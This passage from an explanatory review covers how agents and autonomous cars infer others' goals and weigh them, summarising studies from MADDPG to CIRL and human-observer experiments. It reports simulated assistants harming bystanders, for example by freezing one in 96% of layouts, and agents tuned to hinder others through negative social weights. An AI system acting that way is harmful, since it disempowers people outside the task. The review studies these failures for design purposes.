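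Recognising the goals took less than a millisecond per decision, but simulating what might happen next took about 4.5 seconds. A car that has 90 milliseconds would have time to recognise the goals, but it would need a much faster way to use the result.

### Do agents infer goals without being designed to?

All these programs have a component that estimates goals or represents the other agent. An agent trained only to collect reward might develop something similar if it helped. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues looked for this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) and extended the study in a longer paper with the same title (2022).

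Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. They learned with MADDPG, a method that uses every agent's percepts and actions during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own percept. The researchers then trained a linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of the activity inside one agent's network, to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

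The decoder was right 50 to 70% of the time in the 2018 study and 55 to 80% in the longer paper. Its accuracy was higher later in the game, but it did better than chance even at the first step. When the researchers applied the same kind of decoder directly to the agent's percepts, it was right only slightly more often than chance. The network had therefore turned the percepts into a form from which the other agent's destination was easier to decode.

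This is weaker evidence of inferring intentions than it may seem. Each percept included the other agents' positions but not their velocities, and the network had no memory, so the agent couldn't tell how the others had been moving. It could do little more than work out which landmark each was closest to. A linear decoder can't calculate distances from coordinates, but a hidden layer can, and this alone might explain why the decoder did better with the hidden layer. The longer paper suggests that the early predictions may depend on assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark.

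Decoding also can't show that the agent uses the information, and the researchers found reason to doubt that the agent relied on it much. Agents trained with the standard method had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of the games where the agents covered all three landmarks. The researchers then paired each agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. Agent 3 and its new partners covered all the landmarks in 78% of games when landmark 3 was free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was free.

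The researchers tried several changes to the training. These are the average shares of games in which the agents covered all three landmarks:

| Training method | With partners from training | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MADDPG | 55% | 31% |
| Several versions of each agent | 61% | 30% |
| One network shared by all agents | 33% | 38% |
| Agents listed in random order | 43% | 40% |

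Agents trained by the standard method did well together largely because each had settled on its own landmark, which takes no inference. Listing the agents in a different order in each game made it harder to develop such habits. Agents trained this way did somewhat worse with familiar partners but were better prepared for new ones. The decoding results above come from these agents, because favourite landmarks would have made the decoder's task too easy.

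Doering and colleagues tested whether their network used its estimates of simulated pedestrians' preferences by changing the estimates and checking whether its predictions changed. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted only food, for example, the predicted probability of places to eat rose. Across all such replacements, the predicted probability of the matching places rose by about 34 percentage points on average. Marking the pedestrian's true destination as closed made the network predict it less often, though similar places didn't consistently become more likely. These tests show that the network used its estimates, which its design forced it to do.

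### Seeing only part of the game

Self Other-Modeling and ToMnet both require a full view of the other agent. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) presents LIAM, a method for agents without such a view. An encoder network compresses the agent's own percepts and actions into a short list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, learns to use this list to reconstruct what the other agents perceived and did. The other agents' actual percepts and actions are available only during training. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the agent uses the encoder's output to choose its actions.

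In one of their games, two agents each have to walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can exchange messages, and the agent learns its own colour by sending different ones and watching how its partner reacts. In one recorded game, the agent was red but did not know this at the start. By step 7 the encoder's output pointed to blue, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. After ten steps and several more messages, it changed course and went to the red one. Across many games, LIAM identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

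Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games. In all three, its reward was closer to that of an agent with full access to its partners' percepts and actions than to that of an agent with only a memory. But they tested it with the same ten fixed partner policies it had trained with. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adapts the method to agents that are all learning at once.

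LIAM can learn about another agent only if that agent's actions affect what the observing agent perceives. For example, if a person hidden behind a van stands still and no oncoming driver brakes, the encoder can output only an average over everything that person might be doing.

### Moving to learn more

The car could pull out a little to see behind the van instead of waiting for evidence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that chooses its own movements to find out another agent's goal. The observer assigns a probability to every combination of the other agent's location and goal, and revises these probabilities at each step.

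The observer can also learn about an agent's goal from not seeing the agent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be heading for the north exit or the south exit. It passes a certain corner 90% of the time when heading for the north exit and 10% of the time when heading for the south exit. If the observer watches the corner and sees nobody, it should lower the probability of the north exit from 50% to 10%.

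The observer chooses its movements to maximise the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals, $\sum_g b(g)^2$. With two goals, this sum is 0.5 when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.82 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The observer therefore prefers views that are likely to show which goal the other agent has, whichever goal that is.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see five squares ahead. They counted a run as a success if the observer gave the true goal a probability above 50% by the time the other agent arrived:

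| Observer | Small grid, starts near | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans several steps ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The observers in the top two rows ignored moments when they couldn't see the other agent, while those in the bottom two learned from these moments. Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of inference to the same observations, and learning from these moments gave better results in every setting.

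Planning ahead helped only in the easier settings. When the agent started far away on the large grid, the planner succeeded half as often as the simple rule of heading for the agent's most likely position. On large grids, the planner searched only about four steps ahead, often too few to reach a point where it would see the agent. The planner's advantage is that it doesn't need a rule written for the particular game.

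The observer could pass through obstacles, and the other agent did not react to it. On a street, whoever is behind the van may see the car pull out and react to it.

### Unfamiliar partners and language models

Several recent projects aim to make agents less dependent on the partners they trained with. *MetaMind* (2026) notes that most earlier methods require either correct answers or access to every agent's data during training. These methods must also be given the number of agents and their roles in advance, so they don't transfer to new partners or groups of a different size. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) is meant for new partners in the cooking game Overcooked, but its network still chooses from a fixed list of intentions, such as fetching an onion, and learns from labels that the game provides.

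*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes agents that infer others' beliefs from their behaviour, without communicating. These agents collided less and duplicated less of each other's work than agents that didn't model others. In *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes adding a component for a teammate's behaviour to a learned world model, so that before acting, an agent could imagine how different partners would respond. The proposal is purely conceptual so far.

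Language models offer another approach, because they have learned from huge amounts of text about what people want and believe. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) mentions a framework in which a reasoning model infers its partners' beliefs and intentions in cooperative tasks. Doering and colleagues summarise earlier tests in which language models read stories about people with false beliefs. Some models seemed to do about as well as humans, but later studies found that small changes to the stories could make the models answer wrongly, and that they scored below people on broader tests. Those studies date from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

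Reading a story is also different from watching somebody move, since a story often says what its characters have seen. A car would first have to turn positions and movements into a form the model can use. Doering and colleagues add that a language model can name a pedestrian's likely destination but doesn't normally provide a separate estimate of her beliefs. Without that estimate, researchers can't change the beliefs to see whether the prediction changes too.

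## Simulated games: giving other agents' goals weight

Once a car has a posterior for a pedestrian's goals, it needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule adds a share of the pedestrian's value to the car's own. For each action $a$, the car computes

$$U(a) = V_{\text{self}}(a) + w \sum_g P(g)\, V_{\text{other}}(a, g)$$

and takes the action with the highest total. Here $V_{\text{self}}(a)$ is what the action is worth to the car and its passenger, $V_{\text{other}}(a, g)$ is what it is worth to the pedestrian if her goal is $g$, $P(g)$ is the posterior for that goal, and $w$ is the social weight.

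Suppose yielding still delays the passenger by 4 seconds, but traffic is lighter than before, so driving on delays the pedestrian by only 6 seconds if she wants to cross and not at all if she doesn't. After she takes one step towards the kerb, the posterior probability that she wants to cross is 0.88, and her expected delay is 0.88 × 6 = 5.28 seconds. The car yields if $w$ × 5.28 is more than 4, so the weight $w$ has to exceed 0.76. Before that step, the posterior is 0.5 and her expected delay is 3 seconds, so the weight has to exceed 1.33, which means the car would have to count her seconds for a third more than the passenger's.

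Since the formula multiplies the weight by the posterior, an error in one can hide an error in the other. A car with a weight of 1 that estimates the chance at 0.88 instead of the correct 0.5 acts like a car with the correct estimate and a weight of 1.76. If designers tune the weight until the car behaves well on a test street, they may only be compensating for an inference error. The car will then yield too often or too rarely on streets where its inference is right.

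### Social value orientation in a simulated car

Psychologists express how much people value others' welfare relative to their own as an angle, the social value orientation. Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, trained a simulated car with a reward based on this angle:

$$r = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{\text{car}} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{\text{pedestrian}}$$

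Dividing by $\cos\varphi$ gives a social weight of $\tan\varphi$, which is 0 at 0°, 1 at 45° and 5.7 at 80°. The car's own reward included a bonus for speed, 30 points for arriving and a penalty of 30 for a collision. The pedestrian's part of the reward increased with her walking speed, but only while she was crossing in front of the car. This reward doesn't require a posterior for her goal, because it is based on the assumption that anyone crossing wants to reach the other side quickly.

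Crosato and colleagues trained nine policies with angles from 0° to 80° and tested each on the same 100 scenes. None hit the pedestrian. Below 30° the angle made little difference, and the car usually went through before the pedestrian could start crossing. At 80° the car stopped almost at once for a pedestrian who wanted to cross, but also slowed near people who were only walking along the pavement.

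The intermediate angles caused a different problem. At 50° the car kept speeding up and slowing down, the simulated pedestrian hesitated, and they sometimes reached an impasse. Above 60° the car's average journey became shorter again. A moderate weight therefore doesn't necessarily produce a sensible compromise, because a car that half yields is hard for the pedestrian to predict. Real people might resolve the impasse with a wave, but the simulated pedestrian couldn't wave.

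The weights in this experiment apply to a mixture of points for speed, arrival and collisions, so they can't be converted into seconds. An angle of 30° corresponds to a weight of 0.58, but that weight can't be compared with the 0.76 in the example above.

### A range of possible values

The formula requires a number for what each action is worth to the other agent. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from a set of possible value functions, each of which gives the total future reward that somebody could expect from each state. The acting agent doesn't need to know which of them is correct, or even how many other agents there are. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward

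$$\gamma\, \alpha \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $P(V)$ is the probability of value function $V$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the social weight, which they call a caring coefficient.

Their main test is a grid with a factory where agents make boxes. Each agent has to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and each step costs it a point. In one version, both agents are on the grid at the same time, and the first learns while the second follows a fixed routine. The first agent's weight determines what happens:

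| Social weight | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so this takes a weight above 1. In this game, a small weight gives the full joint benefit, and raising it above 1 only moves points from one agent to the other. If both agents had weights above 1, each would want the other to take the key first.

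Giving other agents' goals a large weight can even reduce the total score. In a version where the agents enter one after the other, the first could give up 12 points to leave extra wood at the factory. With a high enough weight it did so, even though the second agent could have fetched the wood itself, losing 12 points or fewer.

The reward can also lead an agent to never finish, because this avoids the penalty for a final state that it expects to be bad for others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and the agent can always reach an end state. They don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and they warn that if the set is wrong, a policy may seem to help people when it doesn't.

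### Putting oneself in the other's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, take the other's value from the agent's own experience. The agent first learns how much each situation is worth to itself. It then imagines that it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the value of that imagined situation as an estimate of what the real one is worth to the other. A second network learns the weighted average

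$$k \times \text{own value} + (1 - k) \times \text{value after swapping places}$$

where $k$ is the degree of selfishness. Setting $k$ to 0.5 corresponds to a social weight of 1, and setting it to 0.25 corresponds to a weight of 3. Self Other-Modeling also puts the agent in the other's place, but in order to infer a goal. Empathic Deep Q-Learning infers nothing and assumes that both agents value the same things.

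In one of the two games, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a point for every step it survives, up to 500. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which helped them survive because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived less time on average, but they eventually learned to stay safe without harming the cat.

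In the other game, a robot and a simulated human collect nine batteries. Each player's first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that already has five would get 0.5 points for the next one, while a human with none would get 1. The robot can work this out by imagining itself in the human's position. The rewards were most equal at $k$ = 0.5. At $k$ = 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human, who moved at random.

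The method fails when agents want different things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into the wall, but a cat doesn't. A car that imagined itself in the pedestrian's position would value a clear lane, which doesn't help her unless she wants to cross it. This kind of projection is more likely to work for harm, since a collision is bad for almost anything that can be damaged. The researchers also coded the swap by hand and let the robot imagine the cat's surroundings even when it couldn't see the cat, so the experiments don't show that an agent could learn to do this from its own percepts.

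### Estimated rewards, to help or to hinder

A robot can estimate what another robot wants instead of assuming it wants the same things. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (2021) describes robots that infer what another robot is trying to do and whether it wants to help or hinder them. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov game with a single agent.) A robot's reward is its progress towards its own physical goal, plus the other robot's estimated reward multiplied by a weight between −2 and 2, minus a penalty for moving. The robot helps the other if the weight is positive and hinders it if the weight is negative.

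The robots reason at different levels, as in the interactive POMDP. A level-1 robot assumes that the other has only a physical goal. A level-2 robot considers that the other may also be trying to help or hinder. The experiments use a 10 by 10 grid with a yellow robot, a red robot, a tree, a flower and two watering cans. The yellow robot can move the yellow watering can easily, but moving the red one takes effort.

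Suppose the yellow robot wants to water the tree, and the red robot, with a weight of 2, pushes the yellow can towards it. A level-1 yellow robot doesn't realise the red robot is helping and follows it around. A level-2 robot works out where the can is going and meets it there. If the red robot has a weight of −1 and guards the yellow can instead, a level-1 yellow robot keeps trying to move that can, while a level-2 robot gives up on it and uses the red can.

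Across 98 combinations of goals and weights, the model's estimates of the other robot's weight correlated at 0.85 with the true values, compared with 0.78 for an earlier inverse-planning model. For physical goals, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.71. The robots chose their moves using the same model that produced the estimates, which gave that model an advantage. They also planned perfectly and could always see each other, so the test reveals little about how well the method would work with people, who plan imperfectly and may be hidden from view.

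### Keeping the other's options open

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) describe a helper that tries to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible instead of inferring its goal. The theory is that more options are useful for most goals. They cite a proof that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions is to move towards states with more options. The proof doesn't guarantee this for any particular agent.

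The simplest measure of choice is the number of states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. A second measure also considers how likely the leader is to reach each one, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \log_2 p(s)$$

If the leader is equally likely to take each of four exits at a junction, the entropy is 2 bits. If it takes one exit 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, though there are still four exits. A third measure, which is much quicker to compute, uses only the entropy of the leader's next move.

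Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the helper in two small mazes. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked many steps ahead and gave later choices enough weight, but it left the door shut when it looked only a short way ahead and discounted the future heavily.

In the other maze, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. The far-sighted helper kept out of the way. But a helper that looked only a short way ahead and gave weight to later steps blocked the corridor's entrance, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. A car might make the same mistake by stopping across the mouth of the alley where a pedestrian lives, because the street gives her more places to go.

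An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, did worse. It opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but at that setting it blocked the corridor, so none of the three horizons tested worked in both mazes.

The helper used the third measure in two larger games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, and the pursuers caught it less often than when the helpers had been trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, while its reward changes only when it is caught, so the helpers get more frequent feedback. In both games, however, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy,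 whereas a helper in the real world would have to estimate it from observation.

An agent that doesn't infer others' goals will also sometimes set back its own goals to give help that nobody wants. A pedestrian can cross the road whether or not she wants to, so a car that protected her options would stop for her even if she were waiting for a bus. A car that inferred she was probably waiting for a bus would drive on.

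### Control over one's own future

Empowerment is closely related to choice, but it measures how much an agent's actions affect its future state. A leaf in the wind can end up in many places, but it has no empowerment. In a world without chance, empowerment equals the entropy measure above.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose only goal was to increase either their own empowerment or another agent's. In one simulation, an elastic tendon linked two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. When each acted to increase its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and held the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright. When one acted to increase the other's empowerment instead, the other got upright in many cases where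 its own motor was too weak.

They also simulated flocks, in which each agent tends to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. When all 125 agents were selfish, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where all the others acted to increase one leader's empowerment, the followers gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. They all faced the same way, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. These simulations show that agents can help others without inferring their goals, but that the effects depend on who receives the help.

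### When the human's goal is the only goal

The helpers described so far either balance their own goal against the other agent's or don't need to model what the other agent wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot has no competing goal, so there is no social weight to set. It also doesn't copy the human's desires. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the human to have coffee, rather than want to drink coffee itself.

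Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as though nobody were watching, but in this game the human does better by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples would be worth 1.02, which is 0.02 more than one of each. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more.

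Another experiment tested teaching on a grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An ordinary expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A teacher also visits other good spots. Robots that learned from teachers did better on all three measures. They did best when they assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour, because a robot that expects perfect choices can't distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same best path.

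Solving the game exactly takes a great deal of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also works without assuming the human is rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

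A pedestrian who looks at the driver and steps up to the kerb is teaching in the same sense. But a car has to deal with at least two people who want different things, its passenger and the pedestrian. If the passenger is "the human" in this game, the pedestrian's goal counts only as far as the passenger cares about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention robots that serve several people with competing goals as a possible extension but don't develop it.

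### Inferring who expects to go first

Sometimes everybody's goal is clear and the difficulty is coordination. Two people walking towards each other can both pass on the left or both pass on the right, and either works as long as they agree. Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither person could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) had a robot infer which equilibrium the people around it were expecting.

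In one simulation, a robot and two humans had to cross the same open space without colliding. The researchers found eight kinds of equilibrium. In two, all three moved around one another in a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Each of the other six corresponded to one of the six possible crossing orders. The robot began with 50 candidate solutions. At each step it compared each solution's predictions with the humans' actual movements, gave more weight to the solutions that predicted well, and played its part in the most likely one.

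Over 100 simulations, this lowered the costs of all three players compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. With five players, everyone's costs also fell, and the robot benefited more than it had with three. The robot was minimising only its own cost, which included a penalty for getting too close to others. Accurate inference can therefore help other people even when the agent gives their goals no weight, if everyone benefits from coordination. This isn't the case in the earlier yielding example, where one side gains by delaying the other.

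The test favoured the robot because the robot knew everyone's destination, the simulated humans had already agreed on an equilibrium, and the robot it competed against never adapted. Computing time was also a problem with more people. Updating one solution for three players took about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for the robot to run in real time, but with five players each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

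### Whose goals should count?

An assistant that serves one person can harm others without any intention to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to help a user, while a bystander tried to reach goals of its own. They counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random:

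| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure is based on 100 layouts. The most striking is the 96%, which comes from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. In the third row, some bystanders started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed them, because the user had no need to go there.

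An assistant that doesn't know a bystander's goals can't give them weight, but it can still protect the bystander's options. Yang and colleagues tried this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, though, so choosing the weights still means deciding who should be worse off. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

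### How can the car compare them?

Different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. The car can't determine the scale from behaviour alone, because the scale it infers depends on the $\beta$ it assumes. Measuring everyone's losses in seconds avoids this, but six seconds matter more to somebody running for the last train than to somebody out for a stroll. If a designer instead rescaled each person's rewards to the same range, the stroller's mild preference would count as much as the runner's urgent one.

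Even when the agents' values are on a common scale, there are different ways to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with agents who take turns playing with a doll. The first agent decides where to leave it for the others. If it maximises their average value, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the worst-case value, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it loses reward for making things worse but gains none for improving them, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would harm one of the others.

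A large weight for one agent can also harm a third. In another of their examples, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to the second. The owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a weight of 1 for the owner, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. At that weight, the first agent counts the owner's loss of 20 as 200, so the fence seems worth building.

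### What if the goal is harmful?

Some people want others to do badly. Suppose a man enjoys making cars stop, so that his reward is his own benefit $r$ minus the passenger's reward $R$. A car that gives his whole reward a weight of $w$ maximises

$$R + w(r - R) = (1 - w)R + wr$$

At a weight of 1, the passenger's reward cancels out of the sum, and at a higher weight the car tries to make the passenger worse off. One remedy is to count only what people want for themselves, which is $r$ here. This also excludes kind wishes, such as a parent's hope that a child gets across safely, but little is lost as long as the car has detected the child, because the child's own goal still counts. It is harder to tell what people want for themselves from what they want for others, because a man who steps out to annoy drivers moves much like one who wants to cross.

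### Does better inference also help an adversary?

The hindering robot in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* uses the same estimates as the helping one, but with the sign of the weight reversed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could set their caring coefficient so that an agent deliberately makes others worse off. Inference can also help the target. The level-2 yellow robot realised that the red robot was hindering it and switched to another can, though it could do this only because there was a second one.

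The danger would remain without goal inference, because an agent can hinder another without knowing its goal. The stronger pendulum held the weaker one back without any concept of a goal, and someone could freeze a person in place without knowing where that person wanted to go. Knowing the goal does make hindering easier; the red robot, for example, had to guard only one can.

People can also take advantage of a considerate car. Crosato and colleagues note that road users may exploit overly cautious driving. If the car allows for people who step forward only to stop it, it becomes less sure about honest pedestrians too. Suppose a third of the people who seem about to cross are bluffing. The posterior probability that such a person wants to cross falls from 0.88 to 0.59, and the expected loss from driving on falls to 3.5 seconds. A car that gives pedestrians' goals a weight of 1 would then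 drive past all of them, including those who really want to cross.

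## Human observers: how machine inferences compare with people's

Every day, drivers judge what pedestrians want without explicit calculation, so human judgement is a natural standard for programs that infer goals. Researchers have compared human and machine inferences using moving dots, simple shapes and videos of people at home.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were in comparison.

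In some mazes, a wall stood in the alien's way. If the wall was solid, the path around it was about equally good for A and B, and people rated the two goals about equally likely. If the wall had a gap, the shortest route to B went through it. When the alien walked around the wall anyway, people took the unused route into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three used inverse planning and assumed either a fixed goal, a goal that can change, or a possible subgoal on the way. The fourth was a simple rule that considers only the alien's last step. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four trips by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. These are the correlations between each model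 and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-step rule did almost as well as the best model, because in most animations the last step pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The rule failed mainly in mazes with a gap, at moments when the alien's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People still remembered which way the alien had gone at the wall, but the rule didn't include this information.

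The third experiment required a different model. When an alien had detoured through the same spot from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goal model attributed each detour to a change of goal. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also gave the alien's paths the highest probability.

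### Looking for a truck that isn't there

The maze models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so they didn't have to infer its beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied a case where beliefs matter. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots, and he can see the Korean truck in the nearer one. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

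People who watched this concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared in the scene. The model makes this inference by going through combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it computes what the student would see along the way, how that would change his beliefs and where he would go next.

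In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In the second, 176 people knew which food carts somebody preferred, but not which were open, and had to infer the carts' positions from the person's path. Suppose he sees the cart to the north, walks far enough to see the one to the west, then returns to the north. People concluded that his second choice was in the north and his favourite in the west, which makes sense if his favourite was closed. A car makes the same kind of inference when it sees an oncoming driver brake and concludes that somebody may be behind the van.

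The researchers also tested two simplified versions of the model and a formula based only on the direction of movement. The correlations were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the person knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement formula | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

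Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, because it could no longer explain why the student walked behind the building and came back. The movement formula matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, but it had five weights fitted to those ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters.

The full model's score of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour didn't fit the assumption of rationality. The remaining 73 scenarios were of seven types, such as those in which the student went straight to the nearer truck. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and the model predicted almost none of that variation. It correctly predicted how ratings differed between the seven types, which is a much smaller achievement than predicting 73 separate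 judgements.

### Agreement and accuracy

A high correlation means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but they may still be far apart. Suppose people put the chance that a pedestrian wants to cross at 20%, 50% and 80% in three scenes, and a program puts it at 45%, 50% and 55%. The correlation is a perfect 1. But if yielding delays the passenger by 4 seconds and saves a pedestrian who wants to cross 10 seconds, a car with a social weight of 1 should yield whenever the chance is above 40%. It would yield in two scenes if it used people's estimates and in all three if it used the program's.

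In one of the mazes with a gap, the researchers had drawn a path that took the alien around the wall to B. Until the alien turned towards B, people and the best model both wrongly favoured A as the goal, which was a reasonable inference from the path up to that point.

The 2017 study raises the similar possibility that people assume others act rationally even when they don't. A model that makes the same assumption would then match observers better than it matches the people they are observing. The researchers think the assumption is fairly safe for somebody walking to get food, but it may be less safe for a man running through traffic to catch a bus.

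The researchers also chose $\beta$, which sets how consistently the agent pursues its goal, to fit people's ratings. The best values in the three maze experiments were 2, 0.5 and 5. The researchers checked the models on scenarios they hadn't used for fitting, so the high correlations aren't just a result of adjusting $\beta$. But a car would need the right value in advance.

Agreement also does not show that people and the model reason in the same way. Baker and colleagues accept that their participants may have used a general theory of how rational agents behave, or imagined what they would do in the alien's place. Either approach could lead to the same ratings.

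Other researchers check a model's inferences against the people being observed. In *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020) had people control a nurse in a simulated environment. The work was part of research on robots for places like hospitals, where emergencies can change what staff are trying to do. Their model keeps a probability for each possible intention and uses these to predict where the nurse will go. They report that it inferred the players' intentions and paths very well, but the study appeared only as an abstract, without figures. It also didn't compare the model with human observers, so we can't tell from it whether a person watching the nurse would have done better.

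### Tests borrowed from infant research

Infants can't rate probabilities, but they tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the reach to the left was more like the earlier movements. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy, wherever it was.

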